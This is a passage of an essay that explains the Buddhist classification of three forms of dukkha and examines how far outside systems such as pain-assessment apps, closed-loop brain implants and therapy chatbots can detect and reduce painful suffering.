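# The three forms of dukkha and which of them an AI system could reduce

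## The three forms of dukkha and how the texts define them

Dukkha (Sanskrit *duḥkha*) is a Pali word usually translated as "suffering", but its meaning is broader than the English word's. Buddhist authors also apply it to anything unsatisfactory or unreliable, so it covers a toothache, the last evening of a good holiday, and even an ordinary afternoon when nothing hurts. They distinguish three forms. Painful suffering (*dukkha-dukkhatā*) is bodily or mental feeling that hurts while a person feels it. The suffering of change (*vipariṇāma-dukkhatā*) applies to pleasant feeling, because it ends or fails to satisfy. Conditioned suffering (*saṅkhāra-dukkhatā*) is the unsatisfactoriness that Buddhists find in everything that depends on causes, including neutral feeling.

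Anyone who tries to reduce someone else's suffering, whether with a drug, a law or an AI system, has to decide which of the three forms to target. A painkiller clearly reduces painful suffering. Its effect on the other two forms depends on what they are, which the oldest texts don't settle.

The list comes from two very short discourses in the *Saṃyutta Nikāya*, a collection in the Pali canon, and neither defines the three forms. In SN 38.14, which dhamma.gift's *SN38:14 Suffering* gives in Pali and English, a man named Jambukhādaka asks Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, what people mean when they talk of suffering. Sāriputta answers with three nouns, one each for suffering that comes from pain, from formations and from change. Jambukhādaka then asks whether there is a way to understand the three fully, and Sāriputta names the noble eightfold path. In SN 45.165 the Buddha recites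 the same list, in the same order, to a group of monks. In the English version titled *Suffering*, he recommends the eightfold path for the "full understanding" and "utter destruction" of all three.

A note to the translation of SN 45.165 on Access to Insight identifies *dukkhatā* as an abstract noun. This suggests that the list concerns three ways of being dukkha, so one thing could be dukkha in two ways at once. Later commentators moved formations to the end of the list, so that it runs from the form everyone recognises to the form that hardly anyone notices.

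### The terms behind the definitions

The commentators' definitions use a small set of terms, most of which belong to the four noble truths, the framework of the Buddha's teaching. *The Book of Analysis*, an English translation of the early Pali *Vibhaṅga*, lists the four as suffering, its cause, its cessation, and the way to its cessation. Buddhaghosa, the fifth-century scholar whose *Visuddhimagga* ("path of purification") became the standard manual of the Theravāda school, compares them to a disease, its cause, its cure and the medicine (trans. Ñāṇamoli, 1956).

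Feeling (*vedanā*) has a narrower meaning here than in everyday English. The Buddhist Publication Society's *Contemplation of Feeling* explains it as the bare tone of an experience, which is pleasant, painful or neutral. It can be mental as well as bodily. Emotion comes afterwards and adds judgement, will and thought. For example, the sting of an insult is a feeling in this sense, and the resentment that lasts all week is an emotion that grows out of it.

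How feeling arises and what usually follows it matter for any attempt to intervene. *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics* (Harris 2014) illustrates the sequence with an apple. Buddhists use the word "contact" for the meeting of a working eye, the apple, and the visual awareness that depends on both. Contact gives rise to feeling, which is pleasant in this case. Nothing has gone wrong so far, but an ordinary person then mistakes a stream of momentary impressions for one lasting apple, owned by one lasting self and able to satisfy it. This mistake is ignorance. It gives rise to craving (*taṇhā*, literally "thirst"), which is followed by clinging, a stronger form in which the person actively pursues the apple. An awakened person (*arahant*), who has ended ignorance and craving and will not be reborn, sees, tastes and enjoys the same apple without craving it.

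Feeling can occur without craving. Harris points out that painful suffering needs only feeling, which is why the scriptures can describe the Buddha himself as ill, or in pain from a splinter. On Harris's reading, the other two forms of dukkha, the suffering of change and conditioned suffering, arise only where there is ignorance and craving.

Craving also includes more than appetite. It is the thirst for things to continue, to stop or to be different, and Buddhaghosa divides it into craving for sense pleasures, for becoming and for non-becoming. The second noble truth is that craving is the origin of dukkha. The canonical phrase, in Ñāṇamoli's translation, is that craving "produces further becoming", meaning further births and everything that comes with them.

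The aggregates (*khandhas*) are the five kinds of process that make up a person. *The First Truth* lists them as form, which covers everything physical, and feeling, perception, fabrications and consciousness, which cover mental events. "Fabrications" is one of several translations of *saṅkhāra*, along with "mental formations". Buddhists hold that the five have no separate owner.

*Saṅkhāra* is also the first half of the Pali name for conditioned suffering, where it has a broader sense. Harris gives the literal meaning as that which has been caused together. A thing is conditioned if its existence depends on causes, and for Buddhists that is everything except nirvana. Scholars dispute whether the word had this broad sense when the list of three was first compiled, but the commentators assume this sense.

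### What the commentators say the three forms are

Buddhaghosa defines the three forms of dukkha while explaining why birth counts as suffering. The page *Реальность, являющаяся страданием* ("the reality that is suffering") on tipitaka.theravada.su gives the Pali of this passage beside Ñāṇamoli's English. Painful suffering is painful feeling, bodily and mental, and is called suffering because of its nature, its name and its painfulness. The suffering of change is pleasant feeling, bodily and mental, because it causes pain when it changes. Conditioned suffering is neutral feeling together with "the remaining formations of the three planes", because they are "oppressed by rise and fall". The three planes are the levels of existence in Buddhist cosmology, which are the world of the senses and two rarefied heavens above it.

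Buddhaghosa applies the term "suffering of change" to the pleasant feeling itself, because of the grief that comes later. *Scriptural Definitions* explains the phrase "oppressed by rise and fall" as a constant pressure: whatever arises also dissolves, cannot stay in its original state, and has parts that rub against one another in the meantime. This description applies to things in general, including stones.

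The same passage of the *Visuddhimagga* defines four more terms. Concealed suffering, such as an earache, a toothache or a "fever born of lust", is suffering that others can learn of only by asking. Exposed suffering, such as the agony of a man under torture, is visible to anyone. Buddhaghosa then separates direct from indirect suffering, and counts only painful suffering as direct. Birth, ageing and the other items in the standard account of the first noble truth are indirect, since they are the basis on which one pain or another arises. Buddhaghosa, the most authoritative Theravāda commentator, therefore reserves the strict sense of *dukkha* for felt pain, and someone who wanted to build a machine that reduced only felt pain could quote him in support. He would presumably answer that pain will return if its basis remains.

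The other classic definition comes from northern India, in the work of Vasubandhu (fourth to fifth century). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* describes his *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya*, a prose commentary on his own verses, as still the main source on non-Mahāyāna philosophy for Tibetan and East Asian Buddhists. Verse VI.3, in Pruden's English version, *Abhidharmakośa*, states that all impure dharmas are suffering, whether agreeable, disagreeable or otherwise, "by reason of the three types of suffering, each according to its type". Dharmas are the momentary events into which this school analyses experience, and impure ones are those still bound up with defilements such as craving.

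Vasubandhu's prose explains the pairing implied in the verse. Disagreeable events go with painful suffering, agreeable events with the suffering of change, and events that are neither with conditioned suffering. According to Harris's account of the commentary, a pleasant feeling is agreeable when it arises and while it lasts, and becomes suffering when it changes. Vasubandhu also applies each form not only to the feeling but also to the objects and moments of consciousness that accompany it. When a wasp stings someone, the pain, the awareness of the pain and the wasp all count as painful suffering.

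In China, Tao-sheng's *Causes of the Three Kinds of Suffering* also equates the three kinds of suffering with the three kinds of sensation. The match matters, on this account, because each feeling tends to set off its own bad reaction: anger at what hurts, desire for what pleases, and dull confusion when the feeling is neither. Read this way, the pairing is practical advice about what to watch for at a given moment.

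The three forms of dukkha overlap. Conditioned suffering applies to painful, pleasant and neutral feelings alike, because all of them depend on causes. In Harris's account, Vasubandhu's commentary assigns neutral feeling to conditioned suffering only because no other form applies to it. The feeling of a scalding bath, for example, is both painful suffering and conditioned suffering. The feeling of a pleasantly warm bath is both the suffering of change and conditioned suffering. If the bath is tepid and the bather feels neither pleasure nor pain, only conditioned suffering applies.

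Buddhaghosa's definition of conditioned suffering is less clear because it lists neutral feeling and the *remaining* formations, which could be read literally as excluding painful and pleasant feeling. The translator's note on dhamma.gift omits "remaining" and summarises conditioned suffering as "all conditioned phenomena of the three planes". The note is probably right, because the reason Buddhaghosa gives, oppression by rise and fall, applies to pleasure as much as to anything else.

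Buddhaghosa's reason applies to more than he wants it to. Later in the same chapter, in Ñāṇamoli's translation, he admits that even the mental states of people on the path to awakening count as conditioned suffering, since "What is impermanent is painful". He then adds that these states are not part of the noble truth of suffering, the suffering that a person takes up the religious life in order to understand. Vasubandhu avoids the problem by limiting the verse to impure dharmas from the start. Both men accept a sense of "suffering" so wide that nobody need try to get rid of everything it covers. A designer who told an AI system to minimise conditioned suffering, and meant by this whatever is impermanent, would be telling it to reduce the mental states of the path as well as the suffering the path is meant to end.

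If a neutral moment can be dukkha only in the conditioned way, why should anyone call it suffering? The commentators answer this most clearly when they apply the three forms, first to the Buddha's own list of sufferings and then to a boil.

### The eight sufferings of the first sermon

According to tradition, the Buddha named eight kinds of suffering in his first sermon: birth, ageing, illness, death, union with what displeases, separation from what pleases, not getting what one wants, and, "in brief", the five aggregates subject to clinging. (Other versions differ a little. *The Book of Analysis* omits illness and adds sorrow, lamentation, bodily pain, mental pain and despair.) The sermon does not sort the eight into the three forms of dukkha, but Asaṅga, a fourth-century philosopher, did.

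Asaṅga classifies the first five of the eight sufferings as painful suffering. He classifies separation from what pleases and not getting what one wants as the suffering of change, and the last item, the aggregates, as conditioned suffering.

The two middle placements are the debatable ones. Missing someone and having an application rejected both hurt, and Harris remarks that they would most naturally count as painful suffering. Asaṅga puts them elsewhere because they grow out of attachment to pleasure, classifying them by the source of the pain rather than by how it feels. Buddhist authors never settled on one practice. Harris notes that the pain that follows a lost pleasure should strictly be painful suffering, but some texts call it the suffering of change.

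How an outside system classifies suffering affects which treatments count as successful. Suppose a program records a widower's distress every evening, and a sedative lowers the scores. If the program classifies distress by how it feels, his grief is grouped with back pain, and the sedative has worked. If it classifies distress by origin, his grief is grouped with the attachment it came from, which the sedative has not changed.

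The first seven items are events or situations, and a person could hope to be free of most of them on a given day. The eighth item, the aggregates, covers the whole working person, body and mind. Harris reads it as a judgment about the entire perceptual and mental system of someone who has not awakened. On that reading, conditioned suffering is a feature of the whole system and so is present in every moment that occurs in it, whereas the suffering of change belongs to individual pleasures.

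Asaṅga classes ageing as painful suffering, but Buddhaghosa (tipitaka.theravada.su) calls it suffering both because it is itself conditioned suffering and because it is the basis of pains such as heavy limbs, failing senses, lost memory and other people's contempt. He counts death as suffering because it is a basis for pain, and birth because none of the rest could happen without it. The two commentators hardly disagree about old age itself, since the three labels mark reasons for calling something dukkha, and more than one applies to ageing. Relieving all the pains of old age would therefore address only one of Buddhaghosa's two reasons.

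### The inflamed boil

Tsongkhapa (1357–1419), the Tibetan scholar whose work on the stages of the path became the basic textbook of the Gelug school, explains the three forms by comparing them to three states of an inflamed boil. In the first, an irritant makes the boil flare up. In the second, someone pours cool water over it, which brings delightful relief. In the third, nothing touches it.

*Steps on the Path to Enlightenment*, a modern commentary on Tsongkhapa, illustrates the three forms with an open wound instead of the boil. Salt water on the wound makes the pain sharp, which is painful suffering. Cool water brings a pleasant feeling that lasts a few moments before the ache returns, and this is the suffering of change. Without either, the person still has an open wound, which is conditioned suffering. Like Vasubandhu, the commentary includes more than the feeling in each form. When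 a hungry person eats, the pleasure, the mind that enjoys it and the food all fall under the suffering of change.

The image makes the overlap between the forms easier to see. The boil is present in all three cases, and salt or water changes only how it feels for the next few minutes. A nurse who kept it cool all day would change how the patient felt from hour to hour without affecting the boil itself. The commentary makes this point by calling conditioned suffering the root of the other two forms.

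Tsongkhapa, quoted in BW Monastery's *Further Meditation on Suffering*, writes that neutral feelings of this kind "coexist with dysfunctional tendencies", which are what the boil stands for. The tendencies are karma, meaning the effects of past actions, and afflictions, meaning habits of craving, anger and confusion that lie dormant until something sets them off. A neutral moment counts as suffering because these tendencies lie dormant in it.

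The image can mislead here, though, because real boils ache. A reader may well conclude that a neutral moment contains a faint soreness which better attention would reveal, but neutral feeling, by definition, does not hurt. The untouched boil can also be read as something that does not hurt now but will as soon as anything brushes against it. Most of the wording favours this second reading. The teacher whose discourse BW Monastery prints says that neither substance is touching the boil now, but both will come later. 84000's *སྡུག་བསྔལ་གསུམ།*, the entry for "three sufferings" in a glossary to translations from the Tibetan canon, defines the last of the three in two of its texts simply as "potential suffering". The commentary on Tsongkhapa also says that pain is present in potential form when it is not manifest.

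The gods are its best illustration. Buddhist cosmology has heavens whose inhabitants feel no pain, but they still have the boil, because the dormant tendencies remain and will bring them down into painful lives once their time in heaven runs out. The commentary tells readers to renounce that life as firmly as they would a birth in hell.

The texts disagree about whether pleasure is anything more than relief from pain. Vasubandhu's commentary allows that a pleasant feeling really is agreeable while it lasts, but *Steps on the Path to Enlightenment* says that relief "is not really pleasure", only a lighter degree of discomfort. Wisdom Library's *Maha Prajnaparamita Sastra* similarly describes a man whose ulcer stops hurting after someone puts ointment on it, and who then mistakes the ulcer itself for happiness. If pleasure is only relief, a system that provided more of it would just be reducing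 pain. If pleasure is good while it lasts, the system would be providing something of real value, though temporary. The image of cool water on a boil doesn't settle the question because it starts from an injury, and a pleasure that doesn't, such as eating an apple on a good day, might suggest a different answer.

### What it takes to target one form

An outside system is anything other than the sufferer that acts to reduce the suffering, such as a physician, an infusion pump, a government or an AI system. It targets a form of dukkha when its goal includes reducing that form and it acts on whatever produces that form. Side effects do not count, so a sleeping pill that spares someone an evening of longing does not target longing.

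Buddhaghosa compares the four truths to a disease, its cause, its cure and the medicine. *The Four Noble Truths* likewise treats the first truth as part of "a strategy of diagnosis and therapy", with the Buddha as the doctor. A doctor has to find the disease, act on its cause, and make sure that it has gone. The comparison suggests testing whether an outside system can *detect* a given form of dukkha, *act on its causes*, and *verify* that it has fallen. A system can pass one of these tests and fail the next, as a thermometer detects a fever but does not treat it.

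Painful suffering looks like the easiest form to detect, though Buddhaghosa's example of toothache shows that some pain is invisible until someone asks about it. Modern philosophers have drawn a stronger conclusion from this. *Objective Suffering* describes their subjective view, which holds that suffering is a first-person experience, so nobody else has special knowledge of it and it makes no sense to challenge a person's own report. Buddhists regularly challenge such reports by telling contented people that their contentment is dukkha. A system that relies on people's reports will therefore miss much of the suffering of change and conditioned suffering, even when those reports are honest.

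Brady, in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, argues that suffering is necessarily something a person experiences. On the rival view, a person can suffer through damage to their objective properties, whether or not they feel it. Brady objects that this view cannot account for suffering that is itself virtuous and contributes directly to some objective good. If Brady is right, an untouched boil that does not hurt is not suffering in the ordinary English sense, and a detector of unpleasant feeling misses no suffering by ignoring it. The boil might still be dukkha, but a detector would then have to look for a condition of the person, much as a blood test looks for a risk of heart disease, and the absence of unpleasant feeling would be very weak evidence that the condition was absent.

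A system could act on causes at two points in the apple sequence. It could act before the feeling arises, by changing the object, the body or the nerves so that contact produces a different feeling or none, as cooling the boil does. Or it could act on the step from feeling to craving, where the problem is the person's mistake about what the apple is. Acting at the first point is often enough for painful suffering. According to the commentators, the suffering of change and conditioned suffering are both caused by the ignorance and craving that enter later. A system that only rearranges objects does not change that ignorance and craving.

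Verifying that suffering has eased mostly requires waiting. An observer can check on a pain by asking again in an hour, but has to wait until a pleasure ends to see whether it still causes suffering. Relief from conditioned suffering is harder to verify because, from outside, dormant tendencies can look exactly like tendencies that are gone. The gods in the commentary on Tsongkhapa are the extreme case, since a monitor could find no pain in one of them on any day for a thousand years and still be wrong to report a cure.

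That case also matters for a felt-pain objective, a goal for an AI system that counts only painful feeling, as the person reports it or the system infers it. The gods would meet this objective perfectly because they have no painful feeling to count.

Whichever test is used, an outside system can act directly, by changing a person's body, brain or surroundings, or it can teach the person to make the change. A surgeon can lance a boil whether or not the patient understands the procedure, but teaching works only if the person puts it into practice. For example, *Steps on the Path to Enlightenment* advises readers not to become attached to pleasure when it comes. When pain comes, they should consider that a body is the sort of thing that hurts, and not get angry at the fire. When a neutral feeling comes, they should notice that it will pass.

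Mixed cases are common. A drug that quiets chronic pain long enough for someone to meditate relieves the pain directly and also makes it easier to do the work that remains. Buddhist authors strongly emphasise the person's own work when they describe how dukkha ends. In its account of awakening, Wisdom Library's *Visuddhimagga* gives a task for each truth: to understand suffering fully, to abandon craving, to realise cessation and to develop the way. The comparison with medicine is a little misleading here, since a patient can take a pill without understanding anything, while the eightfold path, which both short discourses name as the remedy, is a course of training that the patient has to carry out.

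## Painful feeling and what outside systems can do about it

Painful suffering is the form of dukkha that medicine already treats, so it is the easiest case for the three tests. It includes bodily and mental pain, which arise at different points in the sequence from contact to craving, and a treatment that works on one can leave the other unchanged.

### The two darts

Pain begins with contact, as the pleasure of the apple does. In his introduction to the Buddhist Publication Society collection on feeling, the translator Nyanaponika Thera writes that touch can hurt immediately, whereas sights, sounds, smells and tastes produce only a neutral feeling at first, and any displeasure comes a step later. Buddhists count the mind as a sixth sense, so a thought can cause sadness without any injury to the body.

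The reaction comes after the feeling, and it doesn't always come. Nyanaponika points out that many of the day's weaker impressions register and fade without stirring any emotion. He concludes that a person could learn to stop at the bare feeling on purpose, even when the provocation is strong.

In SN 36.6, the discourse of the two darts, the Buddha asks how a well-taught disciple differs from an untrained person, since both feel pleasure and pain. When untrained people are in bodily pain, they worry, weep and beat their breasts. They then have two feelings, one bodily and one mental, like a man hit by one dart and then a second. The disciple feels only the first dart. For someone with a bad back, the first dart is the ache, and the second is anger at the ache and fear of losing a job over it.

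The Buddha calls both darts feelings, so the discourse doesn't support the common modern retelling in which the first dart is "pain" and the second is "suffering". Buddhaghosa's definition of painful suffering also covers both bodily and mental pain. An AI system whose objective is to reduce felt pain would therefore count both darts, and could improve its score by removing either.

The first dart comes from the body, though, while the second comes from resisting the first. The Buddha adds that the untrained person then turns to sensual pleasure, knowing no other escape from pain. Resisting pain strengthens the tendency to resist it, and escaping into pleasure strengthens the tendency to lust after it. If this is right, a system that distracted someone from back pain with films and snacks could make that night easier but later bouts of pain worse.

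### Pain in awakened people

Someone who had completed the Buddhist path would still feel bodily pain and could still benefit from an anaesthetic. The disciple in SN 36.6 still feels the first dart, and so did the Buddha, as the stories of the illness and the splinter show. This pain can be severe. In SN 36.4, the Buddha compares painful bodily feelings to a bottomless pit in the ocean, and the verses mention pains that threaten a person's life. A trained disciple also falls into the pit but finds a foothold there.

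Buddhist sources disagree about whether awakened people also feel mental pain, as Harris sets out in a note. SN 36.6 and *The Questions of King Milinda*, a Pali dialogue between a king and a monk, support the view that awakened people feel only bodily pain. In another early discourse, however, the Buddha hesitates to teach because teaching foolish people would be wearying and troublesome, which sounds like at least mild frustration. Many Mahāyāna authors go further and describe bodhisattvas, who seek awakening for the sake of all beings, as feeling mental pain out of compassion for others.

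Harris thinks an awakened person could in principle feel mental pain, because mental feeling arises in a part of the perceptual system that ignorance has not contaminated. Such a person would still be free of the grief and frustration that come from craving. If Harris is right, a system meant to serve Buddhist ends should not aim to eliminate all mental pain, because it would then treat a bodhisattva's compassion as a symptom.

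### Medicine and nursing in the monastic code

Early Buddhists allowed the sick to use medicine as well as meditation. The *Mahāvagga*, part of the Pali monastic code, has a chapter on medicines. At the start of the chapter, some monks fall ill in the autumn, and the Buddha allows them ghee, butter, oil, honey and molasses as remedies. He then allows many other treatments.

In a later chapter, the monks have left a fellow monk with dysentery lying in his own filth. The Buddha and his attendant Ānanda wash him and lift him onto a bed. The Buddha then tells the community that whoever would tend to the Buddha should tend to the sick.

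The same passage lists what makes a good patient and a good nurse. A good patient takes the medicine and describes the symptoms truthfully. A good nurse can prepare medicine, knows what will help and what will harm, acts from goodwill, and doesn't recoil from vomit or excrement. The nurse should also be able to encourage the patient by talking about the Buddha's teaching, so the job covers the second dart as well as the first.

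The Buddha does the second part of this job in SN 36.7, where he visits a sick room and teaches the monks to watch each feeling as it arises and to recognise that it depends on the body, which is impermanent. Here he helps by teaching, whereas he helped the monk with dysentery directly, by washing him. Neither passage gives a Buddhist any reason to refuse relief just because it comes from outside, and it is hard to see why an infusion pump would be less acceptable than a jar of ghee.

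### Detecting pain in people who cannot report it

The ideal patient in the code describes their symptoms, but many people with dementia cannot. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* reports that pain affects up to 57% of people with dementia who have an unplanned medical admission, and that hospital staff often miss it. Self-report is the gold standard for measuring pain, so patients who cannot describe their pain need another method of assessment.

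PainChek, a smartphone app, is the most widely used substitute. It scores 42 signs of pain as present or absent. An AI model reads nine of them, all facial movements, through the phone's camera. A carer does most of the detecting, ticking off the other 33 signs, which cover voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the state of the body. The app clearly works at scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2,125,022 assessments, which staff with two hours of training carried out on 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between 2018 and 2023.

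Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, tested the PainChek app on 103 residents of US nursing homes with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two raters assessed each resident at rest and after movement, one using PainChek and the other using the Abbey Pain Scale, which relies more on the rater's judgement. Neither knew the other's result. They agreed in 92.7% of cases for no pain, 69.1% for mild pain, 75% for moderate pain and 83.3% for severe pain. They agreed least on mild pain, which gives an observer the least evidence to judge from. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

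High agreement between two observers shows that they see the same things, but not that the resident is in pain. This problem is common in the field. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a scoping review, lists two studies of the app's forerunner, with 40 and 34 participants, and both used the observer-rated Abbey scale as the reference standard.

Laboratory studies can do better because the researchers cause the pain themselves. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, another scoping review, describes a 2022 system that tried to tell faces showing no pain from faces of people exposed to the strongest heat in a standard set of recordings. It was right 73.2% of the time on people it had not seen before, a modest score for telling apart the two extremes when guessing would be right about half the time. A 2020 system in the same review reached 90% on test images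 with several levels of pain, so results vary a lot with the faces and the method.

A better measure would be the patient's own score. *Real-Time Estimation of Numerical Rating Scale (NRS) Scores*, a 2026 proof-of-concept study, estimates this score from facial expressions. Researchers can check such an estimate only in people who can give a score. Using it on someone with advanced dementia assumes that the disease has not changed how pain shows on the face. Clinicians can check indirectly by giving a painkiller and seeing whether the signs fade, but a drug that makes the patient drowsy will also relax the face.

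SN 36.6 suggests another difficulty. The Buddha identifies the second dart, distress about bodily pain, by weeping, lamenting and breast-beating, which an observer can see or hear. An app that scores voice and behaviour would presumably pick these up too. Observer scores therefore mix bodily pain with distress about it, and they are most likely to miss the pain in people who no longer feel the distress. If two residents had the same broken hip, the app could rate a calm lifelong meditator as having less pain than a frightened neighbour, and the meditator might then get less medicine.

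### Devices that respond to pain signals

Brain stimulation has come closest to passing all three tests without relying on outward behaviour. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and send a current through them. Standard versions use a fixed setting and have worked inconsistently for chronic pain. *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, a 2025 preprint, reports a trial that tailored the location and timing of the current to each patient. All six participants had pain from nerve damage that other treatments had failed to relieve.

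To find out where to stimulate, the researchers first put temporary electrodes into 10 to 16 candidate brain regions, as *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* describes. Over ten days in hospital, they tested the regions in turn, looking for places where current relieved the pain or brain activity tracked it. Five of the six participants had worthwhile relief and received permanent implants that could both record and stimulate.

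The researchers next had to work out when each implant should switch on. The implants recorded brain activity while the participants went about their lives, and the researchers used machine learning to find, for each person, a pattern that accompanied their pain. Pain News Network's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* reports that this stage took about six months. After that, the implant switched on when it detected the pattern and off when the person slept. Prasad Shirvalkar, one of the trial's leaders, called the idea "a thermostat for pain" in Oman Observer's *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise*.

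Finally, the team compared real stimulation with a sham version. Each participant received both, and neither they nor the assessors knew which was on. Real stimulation relieved pain better, and the benefit lasted up to three and a half years. The device therefore detected pain and acted on it, and the sham comparison ruled out most placebo effects. But because the study tested only five people, all of whom had already responded to stimulation in hospital, it shows that the method can work, not how often it would.

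As far as anyone can tell, this device mainly reduced the first dart, the painful sensation itself. But the effective targets lay along circuits that link the cortex, striatum and thalamus and are also involved in motivation and emotion, so some of the relief may have come from minding the pain less. An overall pain rating can't distinguish a weaker sensation from less distress about it.

Direct action can also relieve mental pain. The review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes one patient with treatment-resistant depression. Researchers found that a type of fast activity in the patient's amygdala rose with the symptoms, and they implanted a device that stimulated a different brain region whenever this activity appeared. The depression lifted quickly and did not return. This is a single case, but it is evidence against the idea that only teaching can relieve mental pain.

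Other devices adjust themselves without detecting pain. A spinal cord stimulator works less well when the patient bends or lies down, because the distance between the electrodes and the cord changes. A self-adjusting stimulator measures how the nerves respond to each pulse and corrects the strength to keep that response at a level a person has chosen, but the patient still has to say whether it hurts.

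*Early outcomes with a flexible ECAP based closed loop* describes a test of one such stimulator at seven Australian sites. At clinic visits, patients tried the self-adjusting and fixed modes in random order, without knowing which was which, and then stated a preference. This was a fair comparison of the two modes, but every patient had an active implant, so any overall fall in pain could include a placebo effect.

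### Chatbots and the second dart

In 2022, Piette and colleagues published the trial that best fits the two darts, a study of 278 patients with chronic back pain in the US veterans' health system. One group had ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change how they think about pain and what they do in response. For the other group, an AI program chose each week between a full session, a 15-minute call and an automated message, based on the patient's progress.

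After three months, the AI-guided group scored about as well as the other group on a measure of disability from back pain. After six months, 37% of the AI-guided group had improved meaningfully on that measure, compared with 19% of the other group, and the program had used less than half as much therapist time. Pain intensity also fell meaningfully for 29% of the AI-guided group, compared with 17% of the other. The therapy targets the second dart, but the pain scores suggest that the first may have eased as well. The program mainly decided how much teaching each patient received, and human therapists did most of the teaching.

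Newer systems do the teaching themselves, mostly for depression and anxiety. These conditions fit the second dart only loosely, since they need not start with bodily pain. But they are still mental forms of painful suffering, and cognitive therapy works on both the thoughts that trigger them and the reaction that follows.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Some of that improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. *Development,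 system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* gives effect sizes of 0.627 to 0.903 standard deviations, which are moderate to large for a psychological treatment. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which can inflate the difference between the groups.

A trial nearly five times as large followed in 2026. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to twelve weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the Kai group improved 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 more than the waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, it improved 1.99 points more than the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

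The anxiety figures for group therapy and the waiting list are almost identical, so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. News coverage emphasized that the chatbot, Kai, beat human therapists, but it beat a treatment that hardly worked in this trial. Kai and group therapy had similar results for depression, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* adds that the researchers collaborated with Kai.ai, the platform that runs the chatbot, so the test was not fully independent. Kai's gain over the waiting list is still evidence of benefit, from a large sample.

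The results look weaker when researchers pool the trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression and found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations, but eight studies of anxiety showed almost no effect. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, which found a reduction in depression of only 0.21 standard deviations. A stricter statistical test could not rule out zero effect on depression, and the effect on anxiety was not significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

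One trial followed 400 people for longer and found that, after twelve months, those with access to a maternal health chatbot had the same levels of anxiety and depression as those without (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). All the participants were pregnant or had a young baby, and the comparison group received children's books every month (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). The chatbot offered health information to people whom the researchers had not selected for distress, so the trial is a poor guide to what a therapy program would do, but it does show that access to a helpful chatbot is not enough by itself.

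On this evidence, chatbots can reduce the mental half of painful suffering for some people over a few months. The trials don't show whether users stopped resisting what hurt, which is how the Buddha says the second dart ends. A student might score lower on an anxiety scale after learning to watch a feeling pass, or because the chatbot was available to talk to at night. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow people after they stopped using the program and see how they coped the next time they were distressed.

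### Where relief can fail

The first problem is that a person's report and the system's estimate can disagree. If an implant finds no pain pattern but the patient reports pain, the patient's report should take precedence, because the researchers built the pattern from patients' reports. The signal can also be wrong for mechanical reasons. The brain-stimulation team found that the stability of recordings depended on how closely the permanent electrode's position matched that of the temporary one.

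Patients who cannot speak cannot correct an estimate of their pain. An estimate based on facial expression may be too low for people with Parkinson's disease, which often makes the face less expressive. The two early studies of PainChek's forerunner each included only about two people with the disease. A system rewarded for low pain scores could do well on such patients while leaving them in pain.

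A second problem is that pain warns of injury. People born without the ability to feel it tend to burn themselves, bite their tongues and walk on broken bones. The brain-stimulation trial largely avoided this problem because its participants had long-standing pain from damaged nerves, which was of little use as a warning. A general-purpose system would have to distinguish that kind of pain from the chest pain of a heart attack before suppressing either. The monastic code requires the same judgment of a nurse, who must know what will help and what will harm.

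Mental pain can be a warning too. According to Reichman University, the trial of Kai took place during prolonged security tensions in Israel, when some of the students' anxiety was presumably about real danger. Lowering it may still have been right, since a frightened student can take shelter without lying awake all night. But an anxiety scale doesn't distinguish useful fear from useless fear, so a system designed only to lower the score would have no basis for preserving the useful fear.

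Treatments can also cause pain. Brain implants need surgery, which can lead to bleeding or infection. Opioids relieve bodily pain, the first dart, well, but many patients need larger doses over time and feel ill when they stop. In the maternal health trial, the participants who used the chatbot most had higher anxiety scores. Yesil notes that nobody knows whether anxious people used it more or using it made people more anxious.

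The most serious risk with chatbots is that they will handle a crisis badly. The Therabot researchers warn that generative AI can endanger someone in a mental health emergency if no clinician is watching. When Kai detects acute distress, it alerts a human team that its makers keep on call around the clock. The largest trial so far therefore tested a chatbot with human backup, and its results may not carry over to a program that works alone.

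## The suffering of change and how far an outside system can reach it

A person enjoying a good meal has no pain for a system to detect, but Buddhist authors still count the pleasure as dukkha, for reasons that concern both the food and the eater. An outside system can do a great deal about the food, but it is much less clear what it can do about the eater.

### What is wrong with pleasure

In one early discourse, the Buddha claims to enjoy more pleasure in deep meditation than a king with every luxury, so pleasant feeling itself is not the problem. Harris divides the drawbacks of pleasure for a craving mind into two kinds. Object-related drawbacks arise because the things people enjoy are hard to get and guard, and don't last. Subject-related drawbacks arise because craving remains unsatisfied even while the pleasure continues.

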